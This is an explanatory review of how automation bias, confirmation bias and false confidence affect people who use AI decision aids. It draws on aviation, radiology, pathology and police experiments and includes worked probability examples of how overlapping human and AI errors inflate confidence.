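# Automation bias, confirmation bias and false confidence in AI-assisted decisions

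## What automation bias, confirmation bias and false confidence are

Automation bias is relying on an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Psychologists named it in the 1990s in studies of aircraft cockpits. Romeo and Conti's (2025) review of 35 studies, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describes it as a critical challenge in health care, law and public administration as well. Confirmation bias and false confidence often accompany it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and favour evidence for what one already believes. False confidence is being surer of a decision than its chance of being right justifies. All three matter most where an organisation relies on a person to catch a machine's mistakes, because a person subject to them will approve the mistakes and feel sure of having checked.

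### One X-ray

In an invented case, a radiologist is reading chest X-rays near the end of a shift. Her hospital has installed an *aid*, the general word for an automated or AI system that gives a person advice, alerts or a proposed decision. The aid displays "no finding" for a patient who has a small tumour. The radiologist looks at the film for a few seconds, sees the tumour as a faint shadow under the left collarbone, mistakes it for a blood vessel and signs the report as normal. She does not open last year's film, which is one click away and has no such shadow. If a colleague asked how sure she was, she would say 99%.

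The radiologist showed automation bias when she looked only briefly and left the film unopened, letting "no finding" replace a search she would otherwise have made. This is an *omission error*, which means missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Health Education England, which trained staff for the English health service, warns about this. In its *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, interviewees feared that clinicians under pressure would come to treat a missing flag as a sign of low risk. A *commission error* is acting on wrong advice from the aid. The radiologist would have made one if the aid had drawn a box around healthy tissue and she had ordered a biopsy because of it.

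*Complacency* means checking an aid less often than its reliability warrants. A single reading cannot establish it; one would need to know how many of her last few hundred films she examined properly. She shows confirmation bias when she interprets the shadow as a blood vessel because she already half believes that the film is normal. *Anchoring*, staying too close to the first figure or answer one sees, would be easier to spot if the aid had displayed a number. If it put the risk of cancer at 5%, for example, she might say 10% for a film she would have put at 40% on her own. Her 99% is false confidence if she is right less than 99% of the time over many reports signed with that much certainty. One confident mistake does not settle the matter, since even a perfectly calibrated reader would be wrong in about one of every hundred such reports.

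Other terms apply if the order of events changes. If she had looked first, judged the shadow harmless and then seen "no finding", the aid would have repeated her mistake and strengthened it, which is *false confirmation*. If she had instead suspected a tumour and dropped the suspicion on seeing the aid's answer, that would be a *negative consultation*, in which a person changes a right answer to a wrong one after seeing advice. The hospital wants *appropriate reliance* from her, which means following the aid when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. It might try to achieve this through *cognitive forcing*, a procedure that makes a person think before accepting advice, such as having her record her own reading before she sees the aid's. It might also test whether she catches a *seeded error*, a case with advice known to be wrong that someone has added to her list.

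### When following the aid is reasonable

An error made after following an aid does not by itself prove bias, because following a good aid is usually right. Suppose an aid is correct on 98 films in 100, a radiologist working alone is correct on 92, and their mistakes are independent. On a yes-or-no question, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. Only the radiologist is wrong on about 7.8 films in 100 (0.98 × 0.08), and only the aid is wrong on about 1.8 (0.02 × 0.92), so the aid is right in about four disagreements out of five. If she knows nothing more about the film and always sides with the aid, she makes two mistakes in 100 instead of eight, but each of the two will look like blind obedience to an investigator.

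The assessment changes if she can find out more, and she could have learned a good deal from last year's film. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) includes such evidence in its definition of automation bias. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction shows automation bias if the flight instruments visibly disagree with it, but not if nothing contradicts it. The paper also excludes errors that people make because an unreasonable workload leaves them no time to check. That exclusion is fair to the operator but doesn't help the patient, so anyone who designs a human check has to consider both kinds of error.

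They divide what remains into weak automation bias, in which a person follows the aid without consulting contrary evidence within easy reach, and strong automation bias, in which the person knows of the contrary evidence and follows the aid anyway. They liken the weak form to negligence and the strong form to deference. The radiologist doesn't fit neatly into either form. She never opened last year's film, which is weak automation bias, but she saw the shadow and explained it away, which is closer to the strong form.

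Anchoring differs from both because it can happen without a machine and without a neglected search. The anchor can be a colleague's guess, and a person who carefully goes through all the evidence may still end up too near the first figure. Making someone look longer therefore helps when they have skipped the search, but may do little against an anchor.

### From Bainbridge's ironies to the flight simulator

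The worry is older than the term. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge observed that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates whatever he can and leaves them the tasks he cannot think how to automate. Operators still have to watch the system and take over when it fails, and automation makes both harder. An operator who has not run the plant by hand for a long time loses the finer points of timing, yet has to take over when something is already wrong and the plant needs more than ordinary skill. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm has had no such preparation.

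Bainbridge also cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more variables into account, a person cannot check its decisions in real time, and Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible. Her short paper reports no experiment and argues from other people's studies and from plant experience. Its discussion of manual skill has little bearing on radiologists, but its discussion of checking is highly relevant to them, at least where a hospital buys an aid to detect what radiologists overlook and then asks them to find the aid's own misses.

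Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka defined automation bias in 1996. *Automation Bias*, a later study of pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, used the term for omission and commission errors that arise when people treat automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, so by this definition people make these errors because they stop seeking and processing information carefully.

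People might simply miss things with or without a machine. To test this, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave the same simulated flight task to people with and without an aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the procedure in detail, and its averages match the published rates. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone, which happened 100 times in all. Half the students also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid stayed silent on six events, and on six others it gave a directive that the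 gauges or the map contradicted.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Misses on the 6 events where the aid was silent | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Commission errors on the 6 events with a wrong directive | 3.92 (65%) | not applicable |
| Correct responses on the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The percentages come from the account of the published paper in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). (One sentence in the NASA report puts the aided group's accuracy on the silent events at 65%, but the report's own average implies 59%.) According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, the unaided students did better than the aided ones. That was true by a wide margin on the silent events, but the aided students did better over the whole session because the aid was usually right.

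Only one aided student made no commission error, and 23% made all six. Every aided student remembered afterwards that the gauges were completely accurate. They also underrated the aid, estimating on average that about 82% of its directives were correct when 94% were. Excessive trust alone therefore can't easily explain why they followed the aid when it contradicted the gauges. Skitka found more errors of both kinds among students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility. The participants were undergraduates working for course credit, so their error rates should not be applied to hospitals or cockpits, although professionals follow wrong advice too.

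### Attention as the common cause

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, which had been studied separately, and traced both to attention. Complacency appears when several tasks compete and the operator shifts attention from the automated task to the manual ones. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias occurs in a particular decision when a person gives too little attention to the evidence behind the automated aid's output. They may not look at the evidence, or may look at it without taking it in.

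Experience with the aid connects the two. Each time the aid is right, skipping the check does no harm, and the person finds it a little easier to skip the next one. Psychologists call this learned carelessness. After several hundred correct "no finding" messages, the radiologist would have learned to take only a short glance. That habit is complacency, and it leads to an omission error when the aid misses the tumour. In this respect a very reliable aid is more dangerous than a mediocre one, because its user has so few reasons to keep looking. Competition between tasks cannot be the whole explanation, however. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in people with only one task, such as reading heart tracings with a computer's interpretation beside them.

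### Confirmation bias

The radiologist saw the shadow, so attention does not explain the decision to call it a vessel. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) defines confirmation bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that are partial to existing beliefs, expectations or a hypothesis in hand. Nickerson stresses that it is mostly unwitting. Unlike a barrister, who builds a one-sided case on purpose, a person with confirmation bias builds one while believing that they are weighing the evidence.

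In the classic 1960 experiment on confirmation bias, *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task*, Wason gave 29 young adults the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to discover the rule behind them. They could propose further triples, and he told them whether each one fitted. Many supposed that the rule was successive even numbers and tried triples such as 8, 10, 12, which always fitted. But the rule was any three numbers in ascending order, so no triple of successive even numbers could have exposed the mistake. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed it immediately. Six of the 29 found the rule without first announcing a wrong one, 13 announced one wrong rule and nine announced two or more. The participants had nothing at stake in any particular answer, so the bias does not depend on wanting something to be true, and a radiologist can show it without hoping that the film is normal.

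Researchers disagree about how far the experiment shows a preference for confirming evidence. Nickerson reports an early objection by Wetherick that a person may propose a triple that fits one hypothesis in order to eliminate another, and that the triple alone does not show which aim the person had. Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom attribute much of what others call confirmation bias to a narrower mistake, in which people ask how well the evidence fits their hypothesis but forget to ask how well it fits the alternative. The relevant number is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

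Suppose that nine in ten shadows in that part of the lung are vessels, that 80% of vessels look faint and blurred, and that 60% of small tumours do too. The ratio is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3, so the faint, blurred look should raise the radiologist's belief that the shadow is a vessel from 90% to 92%. If she considers only that vessels look like this, she will feel that she has confirmed it. Nickerson also describes a mock jury in which people who used the evidence selectively to build a single story were more confident in their verdicts than people who tried to weigh both sides. This is a correlation, and confident people may simply be more likely to build single stories, but it is consistent with the radiologist's 99%.

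### Rejecting good advice

People also sometimes trust automated systems too little. Health Education England lists aversion bias, which is a general scepticism towards an AI system that has performed well in evaluation, and rejection bias, which is dismissing a recommendation without due thought because it contradicts one's intuition. Staff who have seen too many false alarms may stop responding to alarms altogether. Jovchevski and colleagues cite experiments on algorithm aversion, in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes discounted its advice even though it outperformed them.

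Measures against automation bias can cause this failure. Health Education England recommends showing the AI's answer after the clinician has formed an opinion, but acknowledges that this makes correct advice easier to reject. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Her warning also applies to seeded errors if there are too many. She also cited a study in which operators performed worse with computer help because they still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer only added to their work.

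By a rough estimate, if the aided students in the flight task had ignored the aid and performed like the unaided group, each would have made about six fewer errors on the twelve events where the aid failed, but about eleven more on the other 88. A countermeasure that works only by making people distrust the machine can therefore reduce automation bias but increase total errors. The balance would differ if the aid were worse, or if one kind of error were far more serious, such as missing an engine fire rather than pressing a button late.

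## How the two biases combine to produce false confidence

Automation bias and confirmation bias often affect the same decision. A person who sees a decision aid's answer first may adopt it and then interpret the evidence to fit it. If they already have a view, they may take the aid's agreement as proof that they are right, even when both have made the same mistake. In both cases the person becomes more confident than the evidence warrants, and can honestly say they checked.

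### When the aid answers first

The radiologist in the X-ray example saw the aid's "no finding" first, looked briefly and took the shadow for a vessel. She then believed she had two grounds for her report, the aid's output and her own reading, although her reading had started from that output.

A single film cannot show the two biases combining, because nobody knows how the radiologist would have read it without the aid. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) gave each physician 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, a series from which the physician could have learned that an AI was wrong. An AI label classed 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician read the label, chose whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

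The labels had no bearing on whether patients recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 other physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| Average per physician | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
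|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The labels influenced whom the physicians treated, which limited what they could observe. In the second experiment, the average physician gave the useless drug to about 23 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and saw about 16 of them recover. Only six or seven went untreated, so the physician had little chance to notice that patients did just as well without the drug. Wason's participants made a similar mistake when they tried only number triples that fitted the rule they had in mind.

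Selective testing can't be the whole explanation, though. Among the patients labelled less sensitive, the same average physician treated 11, of whom about eight recovered, and left about 19 untreated, of whom about 13 recovered. These similar recovery rates suggest that the drug did nothing, yet the physicians rated it at 47 for that group. They apparently counted recoveries after treatment and paid too little attention to recoveries without it.

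People often credit a useless remedy when most patients recover anyway, so the label accounts for only the 20-point difference between the groups, not the whole 67.6. The setting also favoured the AI. The researchers recruited the physicians through an online survey platform, gave them no patient histories and did not tell them whether the AI had passed any tests. Vinas and colleagues think the physicians probably assumed it had. In the first experiment, neither a physician's general attitude to AI nor their rating of this AI's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug, so screening out enthusiasts would probably not have helped. The experiments did not measure how sure the physicians were, but a wrong belief persisted through 60 rounds of contrary evidence.

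### When the aid repeats the person's mistake

Now suppose the radiologist reads the film before the aid displays anything. She judges the shadow to be a vessel and is about 85% sure. The aid then displays "no finding". She treats this like a colleague's separate reading, so her confidence rises and she sees no reason to open last year's film. If the aid had flagged the shadow, she might have opened it.

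This is false confirmation. She kept her original answer, and the aid removed the doubt that could have led her to change it. An auditor would find nothing wrong in the record, which shows that she made her reading without help and that the aid's output matched it.

Agreement with an aid would justify near certainty if the person's errors had nothing to do with the aid's. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no task, an aid is right 90% of the time, and the person answers before seeing the aid's answer. If their errors are independent, both are right in 72% of cases (0.8 × 0.9) and both are wrong in 2% (0.2 × 0.1). They therefore agree in 74% of cases, and when they agree, they are right 97.3% of the time (0.72/0.74).

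Suppose instead that the person and the aid are both wrong in the same 8% of cases, while each is as accurate as before. The person alone is then wrong in 12% of cases, the aid alone is wrong in 2%, and both are right in 78%. They agree in 86% of cases, and their shared answer is right only 90.7% of the time (0.78/0.86). Someone who still assumes independence will be 97.3% sure. The gap of 6.6 percentage points is false confidence. Shared answers are wrong more than three times as often as the person expects.

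| Out of 1,000 cases | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 780 |
| Only the aid right | 180 | 120 |
| Only the person right | 80 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 80 |
| Agreed answers that are right | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Aid's answer right when they disagree | 69% | 86% |
| Aid's 100 errors that cause a disagreement | 80 | 20 |

The last row matters most when people rely on a person to catch the aid's mistakes. A person who looks again only after a disagreement gets a chance to catch 80 of the aid's 100 errors if the two make errors independently, but only 20 if their errors overlap this much. The person and the aid have the same accuracy in both columns, so a hospital can't tell from their accuracy rates alone which column applies. To find out, it has to compare both sets of answers with the truth, case by case.

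Agreement is even weaker evidence when the two sets of errors overlap more. Let *q* be the share of cases in which both are wrong. Both are right in 0.7 + *q* of cases (1 minus the two error rates, plus *q* because the subtraction removes the shared errors twice), so an agreed answer is right (0.7 + *q*)/(0.7 + 2*q*) of the time. Once *q* passes 8.75%, an agreed answer is less likely to be right than the aid's average answer, because almost all the aid's errors then fall among the cases where the two agree, and it is nearly always right when they disagree. As the overlap grows, the person should therefore take disagreement more seriously and be less reassured by agreement.

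The errors of people and their AI aids probably overlap, for several reasons. A radiologist and an aid examine the same film, and a tumour that is faint for one is often faint for the other. Developers commonly train aids on answers that people supplied, including their mistakes. A chatbot may agree with what the user has already said. People may also prefer an aid that makes the same kinds of errors they do. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people agreed more with an AI that made human-like errors than with an equally accurate one that made other kinds of errors. If that holds generally, users will be most comfortable with aids whose agreement is the weakest evidence that they are right.

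The calculation also fails if the person answers after seeing the aid's output. Someone who copies every answer from an aid that is right 90% of the time will agree with it 100% of the time but still be right only 90% of the time. A manager who treats this agreement as two separate judgments makes the same mistake as the radiologist.

### What agreement does to experts

Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied false confirmation, in which an AI confirms a physician's wrong diagnosis. Eleven physicians diagnosed recurrent ear infections in children, first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, and then with an explanation added to it. They thought aloud as they made 330 diagnoses in total. More than two-thirds of the errors were false confirmations. In the rest, a physician rejected correct advice or gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one. According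 to Rosbach and colleagues, who summarise the study, almost no physician revised a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed. Rosenbacke concluded from the think-aloud records that the AI's confirmation kept physicians from seeking other information.

The two-thirds figure may partly reflect good handling of disagreements, because a physician who resolved every disagreement correctly would have only false confirmations left as errors. Physicians who received a false confirmation were also wrong before they saw the AI's answer, so the AI did not create their errors. It may have kept them from taking a second look that would have corrected some, but measuring that effect would require physicians who reconsidered the same cases without advice. The AI slightly improved overall accuracy in the study.

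Rosenbacke and two co-authors later reanalysed a much larger dataset, in which 109 clinicians made 4,512 diagnoses of possible melanoma with an AI's help. They again found a large proportion of false confirmations. Clinicians who gave up correct diagnoses also cancelled most of the gains made by those who accepted correct advice, and this problem was worse among the most experienced. False confirmation is therefore unlikely to be limited to the eleven physicians and one childhood illness in the earlier study.

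None of these figures measures confidence, but Rosbach and colleagues measured it in an online experiment with 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists. Just over half of the group had more than 15 years' experience. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside each image. The percentage matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. The AI, a working cell detector, was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

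The researchers examined cases in which an expert's first and final estimates were both off by more than five percentage points. In 78 of them, the AI's figure was within 15 points of the expert's first estimate and wrong in the same direction. In 139 others, it was further away. The experts were more confident in their wrong final estimates when the AI had appeared to confirm them, with an average confidence of 3.87 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.24 when the AI's figure was far from their own.

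The experts also seemed to give the AI's figure more weight when it was close to their own. In a statistical model of the final estimate, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.60 when the two were close and 0.43 when they were not. The weight of the expert's first estimate was 0.25 when they were close and 0.47 when they were not. Rosbach and colleagues attribute the difference to confirmation bias.

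The data don't fully support that conclusion. When two figures are close, it is hard to separate their effects on the final estimate with a model. The researchers also kept close cases only if the final estimate erred in the same direction as the AI, but did not apply that filter to the other cases. On a simpler measure of how far the experts moved towards the AI's figure, close and other cases differed less, at 0.55 against 0.49. The difference in confidence doesn't depend on the model, but the researchers did not test it statistically. It could partly reflect clearer images, on which people and machines give similar answers and experts feel more confident.

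*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rise in confidence among ten radiology residents, who read 112 mammography examinations twice, four weeks apart. The residents placed each breast in one of five categories of suspicion (the BI-RADS scale) and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The second time, they also saw the AI's output and their own earlier answers. Across 2,230 readings, they changed only their confidence in 14.6% and changed the category, sometimes along with their confidence, in another 9.7%. Confidence rose in 372 of the 429 readings where it changed.

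The share of readings with a confidence of 4 or 5 rose from 70.0% to 81.3%. Exact agreement with the consensus of two expert radiologists rose from 46.6% to 47.6%, a difference that chance could explain, so confidence grew much more than accuracy by this measure. But the residents did improve at the important task of identifying suspicious breasts. With the AI, they placed 82.3% of the breasts that the experts considered suspicious enough for category 4 or 5 in those categories, up from 72.0%, so part of their added confidence may have been justified.

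When the residents changed their confidence but not their diagnosis, they chose "trust in AI over initial judgment" as the reason 83% of the time. They reported that the AI had shown them something they had overlooked only 5.5% of the time. The only other option was "other or unclear", so some residents may have chosen trust because nothing on the list described simple reassurance. Cîrlig and colleagues also had no group that reread the images without the AI, and people may feel surer on a second reading anyway. The study shows that confidence can rise while the diagnosis stays the same, but not how much of the rise the AI caused.

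### Giving up a right answer under time pressure

Experts also abandon correct judgments to follow an aid. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) looked for these negative consultations among pathology experts. The paper reports the same number and make-up of participants, the same images and the same average confidence with the AI (3.64) as the 2024 paper, so the two almost certainly analyse one experiment, and their results count as one piece of evidence.

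The later analysis checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one common genetic test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI (about 7%), an expert moved from the correct side to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In 29 others, an expert moved from the wrong side to the correct one with the AI's help. On this threshold, following the AI did slightly more harm than good. A hospital that measured only the average error would have missed this, because the experts' estimates were closer to the true percentages on average.

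The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, so it is not the chance that an expert gives in to wrong advice. For many of those estimates, a negative consultation could not occur because the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. The rate among the rest must have been higher. On the other hand, estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal, and some experts would have crossed the 25% line on a second attempt without any advice, which the experiment did not test.

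Half of the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown, and the image blurred before the time ran out. Time pressure had mixed effects:

| Estimates made with the AI | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average movement towards the AI's figure (0 = none, 1 = all the way) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those negative consultations (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |
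| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.63 |

The experts relied more on the AI when they were hurried, a statistically significant difference. They did not give up correct answers more often when hurried, but when they did give one up, their estimates were further off than when they had more time. This difference in error size may be due to chance, because there were 19 such cases in each condition and the errors varied widely.

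Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, because hurried people tend to fall back on what they already believe. In their 2024 analysis, however, experts' final agreement with the AI depended slightly less on how close its figure was to their own first estimate when they faced a countdown (a coefficient of 0.56 instead of 0.65). They suggest that hurried experts stop comparing the AI's figure with their own and give it more weight regardless, so that automation bias partly replaces confirmation bias. This is plausible and fits the greater reliance on the AI under time pressure, but the researchers modelled the two conditions separately and did not report testing the difference. A countdown on each image also differs from a pathologist's usual time pressure, which comes from a long list of samples.

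### Do people obey machines or only agree with them?

Some researchers have concluded that professionals are more prone to confirmation bias than to automation bias when they use AI. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024), mental health professionals and psychology students assessed written cases with a mock AI that recommended how to triage patients. They trusted and accepted its recommendations more readily when these matched their initial diagnoses. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that didn't match.

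In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found a similar pattern among 124 Dutch police officers. The officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and for each chose one of two places to intercept the suspects. A mock AI recommended one of the two. The researchers had interviewed police officers to establish which place fitted professional judgment. For example, cash machine robbers usually flee by motorway, so the matching place was near the motorway. Across 294 responses, officers rated their trust in the advice at about 5.3 out of 7 when it matched professional judgment and 4.7 to 5.0 when it conflicted. Officers who trusted the advice more were also more likely to follow it.

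Selten and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on public administration decisions, in which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that an algorithm's recommendations did not override decision makers' existing stereotypes. People were more likely to trust a recommendation that fitted those stereotypes, a pattern called selective adherence. This is particularly worrying when the algorithm has learned from past decisions that reflected the same stereotypes, because the stereotypes will then lead the official and the algorithm to the same conclusion.

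These results do not rule out automation bias. The Dutch officers' average trust in conflicting advice was above the scale's midpoint, which does not fit the paper's claim that they trust only advice that confirms what they think. The scenarios also had no correct answer, so neither following the AI nor ignoring it was demonstrably a mistake.

Trusting advice more when it matches one's own judgment can be reasonable. In the calculation with independent errors, the aid is right 97.3% of the time when the person agrees with it and 69% of the time when the person does not. A sensible officer who knew those figures would report more trust in matching advice. It becomes a bias if the officer favors matching advice more than the evidence justifies, or stops searching too soon because the aid agrees. An experiment that measures only trust cannot distinguish this bias from good judgment.

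Obedience and selective agreement also occur in the same people. The pathology experts seldom crossed the 25% line to join the AI, but even when its figure was far from their own, they gave it a weight of 0.43 in their final estimates, nearly as much as they gave their first judgment. A person can move halfway towards an estimate, but an officer choosing between two places must accept or reject the advice outright. Experiments with two options may therefore make people look more independent than they are.

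Which tendency prevails seems to depend first on whether the person already has a view. The physicians treating an invented disease had no prior opinion to weigh against the label, and they followed it. The police officers and psychologists had professional opinions about familiar situations. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, also reports that physicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgment.

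The strength of the initial view matters too. The mammography residents changed their category or their confidence in 77% of readings when their initial confidence was 1, but in only 5% when it was 5. Part of this difference arises because a confidence of 5 could not rise further. The more experienced pathology experts relied less on the AI. In the ear infection study, physicians who were unsure sometimes switched to a wrong AI diagnosis after seeing its explanation. But experience does not reliably protect clinicians. In the melanoma data, giving up correct diagnoses was a larger problem among the most experienced clinicians.

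Familiarity with an aid probably increases automation bias. Selten and colleagues point out that the bias occurs mainly in fields where people have used highly reliable systems for a long time. The officers in their study met the mock AI in at most three scenarios, too few to develop the learned carelessness that comes from hundreds of correct outputs. Professionals who question an unfamiliar aid in an experiment may stop questioning it after a year of daily use, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

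The two tendencies let different mistakes through a human check. People who obey the aid will miss errors they could have recognised on their own. People who follow it only when they agree will catch many of those errors, but they will approve the ones they share with the aid and reject some of its correct advice. In the example with overlapping errors, this second group could catch at most 20 of the aid's 100 mistakes, and they would feel most confident about the other 80.

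## How often experts follow wrong advice from a machine

In some studies, experts followed a machine's wrong advice in about 6% of cases. In others, they erred in most of the cases where the advice was wrong. People and tasks differ, but much of the variation comes from what researchers count. Suppose an aid is wrong in 25% of cases, clinicians working alone would get 80% of those cases right, and the aid leads them to a wrong answer in 30% of these. The aid then misleads clinicians in 6% of all cases (0.25 × 0.8 × 0.3), but in 30% of the cases in which it could have misled them.

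### What the older reviews counted

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in *Automation bias: a systematic review of frequency, effect mediators, and mitigators*, reviewed studies from health care and other fields. They reported negative consultations, in which a person drops a correct decision for a machine's wrong one, in 6 to 11% of cases. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which clinicians using a diagnostic system did this 6% of the time. Pathology experts in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment did so in about 7% of their estimates. These rates are shares of all cases, including those in which the advice was right.

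Later papers often quote a 26% increase in wrong decisions and credit it to different sources. The figure comes from Goddard and colleagues, who pooled a few studies and found that the risk of a wrong decision was 1.26 times as high with wrong computer advice as without the computer. The increase is relative, so it would turn an error rate of 20% into about 25%. It doesn't mean that 26% of people follow wrong advice.

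The 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera is more useful for its account of when automation bias occurs. According to Romeo and Conti, Lyell and Coiera tied the bias chiefly to mental load and found that people trust an aid too much when its output is hard to verify. Goddard and colleagues had already listed workload, time pressure and complex tasks as factors that make the bias worse, and experience and confidence in one's own decision as partial protection. Both reviews predate today's chatbots, so their percentages are out of date, but the same conditions recur in the newer experiments.

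Romeo and Conti's review covers 35 experiments from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. Eleven of the experiments are from health care and five from national security. They measured automation bias in at least three ways, so no single rate can summarise the results: how often people agreed with wrong advice, how often they switched their answer to match the aid's, and how far they moved a numerical estimate towards the aid's. The reviewers searched for papers that mentioned automation bias, over-reliance or cognitive bias, which probably favoured studies that set out to find the problem.

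### Planted errors in mammograms, heart tracings and diagnoses

Some of the largest drops in accuracy come from a mammography experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in *Radiology* in 2023. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the procedure. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested category. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

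| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Even very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. Some of the errors in the third column would have happened anyway, since radiologists misrated about one mammogram in five even when the suggestion was right. Because the table compares wrong suggestions with right ones, the difference combines the harm from a wrong suggestion with the loss of help from a right one. A group reading without suggestions would have separated the two. Some of the errors also matter little in practice, because women with a normal mammogram (category 1) and women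 with a harmless finding (category 2) both go back to routine screening.

Experience protected radiologists against only one kind of mistake. According to Romeo and Conti, less experienced radiologists more often accepted a category that was too high (a commission error), but omission errors were about equally common in all three groups. Hospitals should therefore not expect much from seniority alone when they rely on senior staff to catch what an aid overlooks. In an experiment by Matzen and colleagues, which Romeo and Conti also review, people similarly found it harder to notice that an AI had missed a target than that it had raised a false alarm.

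In an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues (2026), which Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from the National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study had only ten readers, and the researchers had filled the set with AI errors. It is still more informative about omission errors than the mammography table, because it shows how the same readers performed without AI.

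Heart specialists did little better than breast radiologists. Bond and colleagues (2018) showed 15 cardiology fellows and 15 other physicians electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) with automated diagnoses. Half of the diagnoses were wrong. Romeo and Conti report that incorrect diagnoses cut the fellows' accuracy from 85% to 42% and the other physicians' from 86% to 27%. Both groups were less confident when the automated diagnosis was wrong, whereas the pathology experts grew more confident when an AI repeated their mistake. A wrong diagnosis that conflicts with the tracing can make a physician uneasy and still change the physician's answer.

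In a larger experiment, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge from written cases whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease had caused a patient's respiratory failure. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. A model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points, to 14.2 points below their accuracy with the ordinary model. Accuracy fell far more after wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment, but the two falls aren't directly comparable, because clinicians in this study judged three possible causes for each patient and a model that is wrong about one can still be right about the others.

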